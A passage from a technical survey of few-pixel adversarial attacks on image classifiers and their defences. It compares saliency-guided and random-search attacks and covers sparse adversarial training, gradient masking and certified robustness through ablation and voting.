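GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, less than half the ensemble's maximum. In timed runs on CIFAR-10, it was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three of the ensemble's attacks in full. When an earlier version of GRS ran for 23,000 steps, nearly the ensemble's maximum computation, it was stronger than the ensemble on eight of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, level on four and still weaker on the ℓ2-trained ResNet.

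A tester who wants the tightest estimate of robust accuracy should still run both GRS and the ensemble. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS changed the predicted label of 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble changed the predicted label of 263 that GRS missed. On the robust ImageNet transformer, the two together reduced robust accuracy to 23.4%.

### How much the gradient contributes

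The paper also reports tests on five CIFAR-10 models with parts of the attack removed. The table shows how much robust accuracy rose as a result. The first row is for a change to GRS itself, and the others are for changes to the earlier version, which performed equally well on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the attack | Rise in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept every swap | 11.5 to 29.2 points |
| Use no gradient at all | 1.3 to 5.9 points |
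| Give new pixels random colours | 0.9 to 2.5 points |
| Choose pixels at random | 0.5 to 1.3 points |

Accepting every swap without checking the loss also raised the attack's failure rate by 9.1 to 24.0 percentage points on the five ImageNet models. Checking the loss therefore matters much more than the guidance. Within the guidance, choosing the colour matters more than choosing the location, although saliency maps are meant to help choose the location.

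The gradient may help even less than these modest gains suggest. Every version in the table ran for the same number of steps, but a step with a gradient takes three times as much computation as one without. A search with no gradient could run 30,000 steps with the computation needed for 10,000 guided ones, and the paper doesn't test how much of the gap this would close.

Another test varied how closely the attack followed the ranking when adding pixels. It used 500 images, two robust ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers, and a budget of 50 pixels.

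| Choice of pixels to add | Robust accuracy, first model | Robust accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Loosely guided, T = 4 | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Closely guided, T = 1 | 13.0% | 11.0% |

The attack got more images misclassified by choosing pixels at random than by following the saliency ranking closely. Following the ranking loosely was better than random choice, but only by seven images on the first model and one on the second. When the attack could propose a failed pixel again immediately, even loose guidance did worse than random choice, leaving 10.0% and 9.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 8.8% and 8.2% for random choice.

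One of the two models trained on Sparse-PGD attacks was an exception. On this model, the rankings were reversed and the recommended colours were no better than chance, so the gradient should have been useless. Yet GRS reduced robust accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS, and removing the guidance weakened the attack. The paper doesn't explain this, but the effect of a single swap evidently doesn't capture everything that matters over a long search.

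### Spreading a fixed budget by a map

A map may be more useful when the attack makes many faint changes, because the gradient's predictions are more accurate for small steps. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested this with a limit on the total change, equal to an average of 4/255 per colour value, and a limit of around 12/255 on the change to any single value. An attack that reaches the total limit must therefore alter at least about a third of the image's values.

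If the classifier is linear and the attack limits only the total change, the attacker lowers the margin most by changing the values with the largest gradients, as the saliency argument claims. Suppose each brightness level of change lowers the margin by 3 for one value and by 1 for another, and the attacker can divide 12 levels between them in any way. Splitting the change evenly lowers the margin by 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 24, while applying it all to the first value lowers the margin by 12 × 3 = 36.

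Shirian and Vadaei computed a gradient map once, at the clean image, and scaled it to have a mean of 1. Their attack maximises

J(δ) = J_adv(x + δ) + w/(D·b) · Σ (M_i − 1)·|δ_i|

J_adv is the usual classification loss, D is the number of colour values and b is the average change allowed. M_i is the map's score at value i, and w sets the map's influence. The actual formula smooths |δ_i| slightly near zero. Each unit of change adds 2 to the sum where M is 3 and subtracts 0.5 where M is 0.5, so moving one unit from the second place to the first raises the sum by 2.5. The map steers changes toward high-scoring values but doesn't forbid any change that the limits allow.

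On ten robust models, the guided attack succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more often than the best of three general-purpose gradient attacks under the same limits. The guided attack put 19% to 30% of its total change into the highest-scoring tenth of the image. The general-purpose attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% there, barely more than an even spread would.

Shirian and Vadaei then replaced the map with several controls, using 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 500 from ImageNet. The table gives success rates.

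| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |
| Real, without subtracting 1 | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the real map added 9.4 points over using no map, while a shuffled map, which contains no information about where the classifier is sensitive, added 4.0. On ImageNet, the gains were 12.8 and 5.2 points. About two-fifths of the benefit therefore came from distributing the budget unevenly. Without the shuffled map for comparison, the whole benefit would have seemed to come from saliency. On CIFAR-10, even a map that favoured the least sensitive places did as well as a shuffled one.

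The remaining gain depends on the map's contents, and it persists after smoothing, so it doesn't come only from a few extreme pixels. The last row shows why the formula subtracts 1. Without the subtraction, the formula rewards every change, which pushes the attack toward making changes everywhere.

More guidance didn't always raise the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 10.2% to 20.6% as w increased from 0 to 0.35, then fell to 14.7% at w = 1, even though the changes became more concentrated in the highest-scoring places. On ImageNet, the rate peaked at 43.0% with w = 0.75. In the pixel search, too, loose guidance worked better than both random choice and close guidance.

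The guided attack was still weaker than ℓ1-APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that is designed for limits on total change and controls how many values each step alters. Adapted to the same limits, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 32.6% of images for a CIFAR-10 model and 69.0% for an ImageNet model, compared with 18.0% and 36.0% for the guided attack. The saliency map may therefore mainly correct a weakness of general-purpose attacks, which spread their changes too evenly. Adding the map to ℓ1-APGD would test this, but Shirian and Vadaei report no such test.

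### When to follow the map

Guidance helps most when each change is faint, the gradient comes from the target classifier, and the attacker can try only a small part of the image. Wang and colleagues tested these conditions by varying the order in which GreedyPixel tried pixels. Each pixel value could change by 4/255.

| Source of the order | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, success within 20,000 queries |
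|---|---|---|
| Target's gradients | 1,510 | 86.1% |
| Best substitute's gradients | 1,997 | 60.0% |
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image with every pixel order tested, so the saliency map saved queries but didn't raise the success rate. On ImageNet, 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, and the order made a large difference. Most of the saliency map's advantage disappeared when the gradients came from a substitute model.

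Wang and colleagues also tried restricting the attack to the half of the image with the highest scores. This version ended with a higher margin than the one that could use every pixel, so it is safer to use a saliency map to decide what to try first than to rule pixels out.

The saliency map is least reliable when the attack repaints whole pixels, when the search has already found the easy improvements, or when the defender has trained the model on gradient-based pixel attacks. An attacker can check the map's reliability by trying some changes and comparing the results with its predictions. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the ranking of pixels to remove had a correlation of at least 0.36 with the true ranking on the five CIFAR-10 models where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

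Keeping a change only if it improves the loss protects the attack in all these cases, because a bad suggestion wastes a step but can't undo earlier progress. The check takes one forward pass, which a gradient-based attack has to make anyway. But if two changes help only when made together, as in the AND gate described earlier, a search that tests them separately will reject both. GRS reduces this risk by swapping many pixels at once in its early steps, and starting again from a different random set can also help. On nine of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, two separate runs of 10,000 steps caused more images to be misclassified than one run of 23,000.

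## Defences against local distortions

Adversarial training can make a classifier much more resistant to few-pixel attacks, but only if the attack used in training also changes just a few pixels and finds ones that cause misclassification. A model can appear resistant only because its gradients steer the attack's search away from changes that would work, so some defences include a mathematical proof of robustness.

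### Training on sparse attacks

Sparse adversarial training (sAT), as Zhong and Liu describe it, is adversarial training with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD as the attack. A variant, sTRADES, uses the same attack but takes its loss from an older training method called TRADES:

loss = L(x, y) + β · D( p(x), p(x + r) )

L is the usual loss on the unaltered image. D measures how much the class probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the unaltered one, and β sets the weight of this term. If the classifier gives an unaltered cat photograph an 80% probability of "cat", sAT pushes the probability for the attacked version towards 100%, while the second term of sTRADES pushes it towards 80%.

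The attack used in training needs a much larger pixel budget than the attack the model is meant to withstand. In 20-pixel tests on CIFAR-10, an sTRADES model trained on 20-pixel attacks had 34.0% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). Training on 120-pixel attacks raised this to 61.7%, but training on 200-pixel attacks gave only 55.5%. A 20-step attack often chooses poor locations, and a larger budget probably helps by covering more of the good ones. Zhong and Liu also vary the attack by picking the projected or unprojected version of Sparse-PGD at random for each batch. Using only one version reduced robust accuracy to about 40%.

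The next table compares types of training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images comes from Zhong and Liu, and robust accuracy from the 2026 tests of Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.1% with only 10 pixels |
| Small ℓ∞ changes, five models | 84.6% to 92.4% (four models) | 3.1% to 8.5% |
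| Small ℓ2 changes, four models | 89.8% to 95.2% | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 58.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, sAT lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about nine percentage points and sTRADES by about four. The effect varies by dataset. On traffic signs, sAT lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 83.0% to 86.2%.

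Training on a weak pixel attack protects mainly against that attack. Two models that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD₀ kept 56.0% and 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD₀, but 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA.

### When the gradient hides the weakness

Training on a gradient-based attack can cause gradient masking. The training loss can fall because the model becomes resistant or because its gradients change so that they direct the attack to harmless pixels. sAA includes Sparse-RS to guard against this masking.

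The two sparse-trained models in the table show clear signs of masking. With a budget of 20 pixels, their robust accuracy is 75% to 84% under Sparse-PGD, but 35.2% for sAT and 61.4% for sTRADES under Sparse-RS, which uses random search. The gap for sAT widens as the budget grows.

| Pixel budget | Better version of Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
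| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Letting an attack change six times as many pixels should make it far stronger. This is true of random search, but Sparse-PGD hardly improves, so its failures are weak evidence of how many damaging pixel sets exist.

In a more extreme case, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, reduced the training attack from 20 steps to one to save time. The resulting sAT model correctly classified 90.4% of images attacked in one step, more than the 77.5% it classified correctly without an attack, but its robust accuracy under sAA was 0.0%. When they scaled the one-step changes down to between 10% and 80% of their size, accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the one-step attack missed the weakness because it chose the wrong locations, not because its changes were too large.

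Softer training targets largely solved this problem. Zhong and colleagues used the model's earlier predictions as part of the target, so the model was no longer trained towards full confidence in the true label. They combined this with the sTRADES loss and added random noise to the training images. With a one-step attack, the method reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% after five and a half hours for the original sTRADES. With 20 steps, it reached 65.5%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.2%.

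Random search alone isn't a sufficient test either. When attacks could change up to 50 pixels, a robust ImageNet transformer kept 40.3% accuracy under Sparse-RS, which uses random search, but only 30.5% under the better version of the gradient-based Sparse-PGD. A defence therefore needs testing with both kinds of attack, because gradient masking can make gradient-based attacks fail, and random search can miss successful changes when the search space is large.

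### Patches that fit the same pixel budget

Even the combined test can overstate robustness. Zhong and Liu also ran versions of the three sAA attacks restricted to square patches. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels change at most 18 pixels, so they are allowed under the 20-pixel limit, and two patches of 10 by 10 are allowed under the 200-pixel limit. The table gives robust accuracy under both kinds of test.

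| Model | Pixel budget | Pixels anywhere | Two square patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 | 61.2% | 10.0% |

An attack that can change pixels anywhere could have chosen the same patches. If the two tests used the same models, as the identical accuracies on unaltered images suggest, the true robust accuracies are at most 46.7% and 10.0%. In that case, the 58.0% that GRS found for sTRADES is probably also too high.

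Zhong and Liu attribute the gap to training that did not protect against an unfamiliar type of change. The unrestricted searches also contributed to the gap by missing solutions within their budget. A search that swaps scattered pixels may rarely propose a solid block, even where neighbouring pixels have a strong effect together. The unrestricted search did better than the patch search on ordinary classifiers, so the problem appears to come with the sparse training.

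Training directly on patches helped. Robust accuracy against the two patches rose to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet-100.

### Certificates from a vote

A certified defence proves that no change within a given budget can alter the label, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone searches. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such a proof by classifying many incomplete copies of an image:

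1. Keep h randomly chosen pixels of the image and blank out the rest.
2. Classify the result with a network trained on images of this kind.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, with a new random choice each time.
4. Output the class with the most votes.

The network has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi encode each pixel as its three colour values and one minus each of them. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), while a missing pixel becomes six zeros.

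An attacker who changes k pixels can affect a vote only if the copy includes at least one of them. For an image of d pixels, the share of copies that do is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, h)/C(d, h)

where C(d, h) is the number of ways to choose h pixels from d. In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the true class to another. If the true class has a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − Δ. The label is therefore safe if

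p − Δ > 1/2

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With 75 pixels kept in each copy, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Pixels changed | Copies affected | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 76.3% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 8 | 45.7% | 95.7% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | Impossible |

Suppose 9,400 of 10,000 copies of a cat photograph are classified as "cat". With 95% confidence, the true share is at least 93.6%. Changing seven pixels can reduce this share by at most 41.4 percentage points, to 52.2%, so the label is safe. Changing eight could reduce it to 47.9%, so the certificate covers at most seven changed pixels.

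In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiment, keeping 75 pixels gave a median guarantee of seven pixels, meaning that at least half of the test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to remain so after any change to seven pixels, including a patch. But accuracy on unaltered images was 78.25%, compared with 93.02% for an ordinary network. Keeping 150 pixels raised accuracy to 85.22% but cut the median guarantee to four. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels gave a median guarantee of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61.0%.

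The guarantees are conservative because they assume that a changed pixel alters the classification of every copy that contains it, which won't happen in practice. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's classifier had a median guarantee of eight pixels, while the Pointwise attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat it. For a typical image, the smallest change that causes misclassification lies between those figures.

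Later work tightened the proof or replaced the random copies. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the guarantee to a classifier's top few labels. They proved that for 69.2% of ImageNet images, the true class would stay among the top three after any change to five pixels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels among many small models that vote on the class. No two models share a pixel, so each changed pixel can alter at most one vote. If "cat" leads by 26 votes, an attacker must switch at least 13 votes from "cat" to the runner-up to produce a tie. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to withstand 12 or 13 changed pixels, depending on how the system breaks ties. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 13 pixels,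 compared with 10 for the improved version of randomised ablation, and certification was up to 3,000 times faster. The guarantee also holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence, and it covers tampering with the same pixels in the training images.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) also gives exact guarantees. They are somewhat smaller than Levine and Feizi's, but computing them takes at most 100 evaluations per ImageNet photograph. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) uses no vote. Its simple classifier, Box-NN, improved on earlier certificates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

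Other researchers try to prove that an existing network is robust, without turning it into a voting system. This is difficult because an attacker could choose from so many sets of pixels. CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), needs fewer checks because it verifies larger sets. Proving that no change to a set of 50 pixels alters the label, for example, covers all 19,600 ways of choosing three of them. CoVerD selects larger sets that together cover every possible choice. The tighter bounds in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead uses branch and bound, a method that splits the possibilities into groups and discards any group it can prove safe.

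### Saliency maps as a defence

A defender can also use a saliency map to look for an attack. Edward Chou, Florian Tramèr and Giancarlo Pellegrino introduced SentiNet in 2018 to detect patches that dominate a classifier's decision. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that supports the predicted label, then pastes that region onto clean images. If the region contains an adversarial patch, the classifier will give many of these images the same label, which usually won't happen with an ordinary piece of an object. Because the pasted region could also change the label by covering something important, SentiNet pastes a meaningless pattern in the same place and records the classifier's confidence.

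Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet against attackers who knew how it worked and built patches to defeat its individual components, and they reported that it remained effective. This evidence applies to patches that work on many images. A patch made for one image may have no effect on others, so SentiNet's pasting test could miss it. The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues, for example, failed when moved by even one pixel. SentiNet could also miss scattered pixel changes, because they needn't form a region for Grad-CAM to find.

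Pixel deflection, which Aaditya Prakash and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to remove the attack instead of detecting it. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the image. A class activation map makes replacements less likely on the main object, where they would interfere more with correct classification.

Prakash and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Later the same year, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini assumed that the attacker knew both, and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. The defence replaced pixels at random, which blocked the usual gradient calculation but did not make the classifier robust. Athalye and Carlini got around this by running the defence normally on the forward pass and treating it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient.

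Their attack made faint changes to the whole image, but pixel deflection also has an obvious weakness against local attacks. If it replaces 100 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph at random, it will hit an average of only 0.1 of 50 altered pixels. Because it avoids the main object, a hit is even less likely when the altered pixels are there. Any protection would have to come mostly from the smoothing.

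Saliency maps can also guide training. Mangla and colleagues proposed using them to create altered training images, instead of searching for the most damaging change to each image. If a dataset already includes object boxes or outlines, these can serve as the maps, so producing the altered images takes almost no extra computation.

The finished classifier doesn't use the maps, so an attacker who can compute its gradients is attacking the whole defence. Mangla and colleagues tested mainly with PGD and found improved robustness on four image collections. Because PGD depends on gradients, resistance to it alone can't rule out gradient masking.

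Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, use the map to protect part of each training image. Ordinary adversarial training can destroy fine details that help a classifier, so they remove the attack from the salient region:

r′ = r ⊙ (1 − M)

M is 1 where the map marks a value as salient. A person can draw the map, or a trained network can supply it. In the automatic version, the map marks the smallest set of values that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total size.

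Redgrave and Czajka tested the resulting models with AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based attacks with random search. Accuracy on unaltered images rose, and robust accuracy stayed level or improved, with the largest gains against the faintest attacks. AutoAttack could change values in the protected region, which the training attack never touched, by up to 8/255. The test therefore covers an attacker who knows about that region and makes equally faint changes only there, but not one who makes large changes to a few of its pixels.
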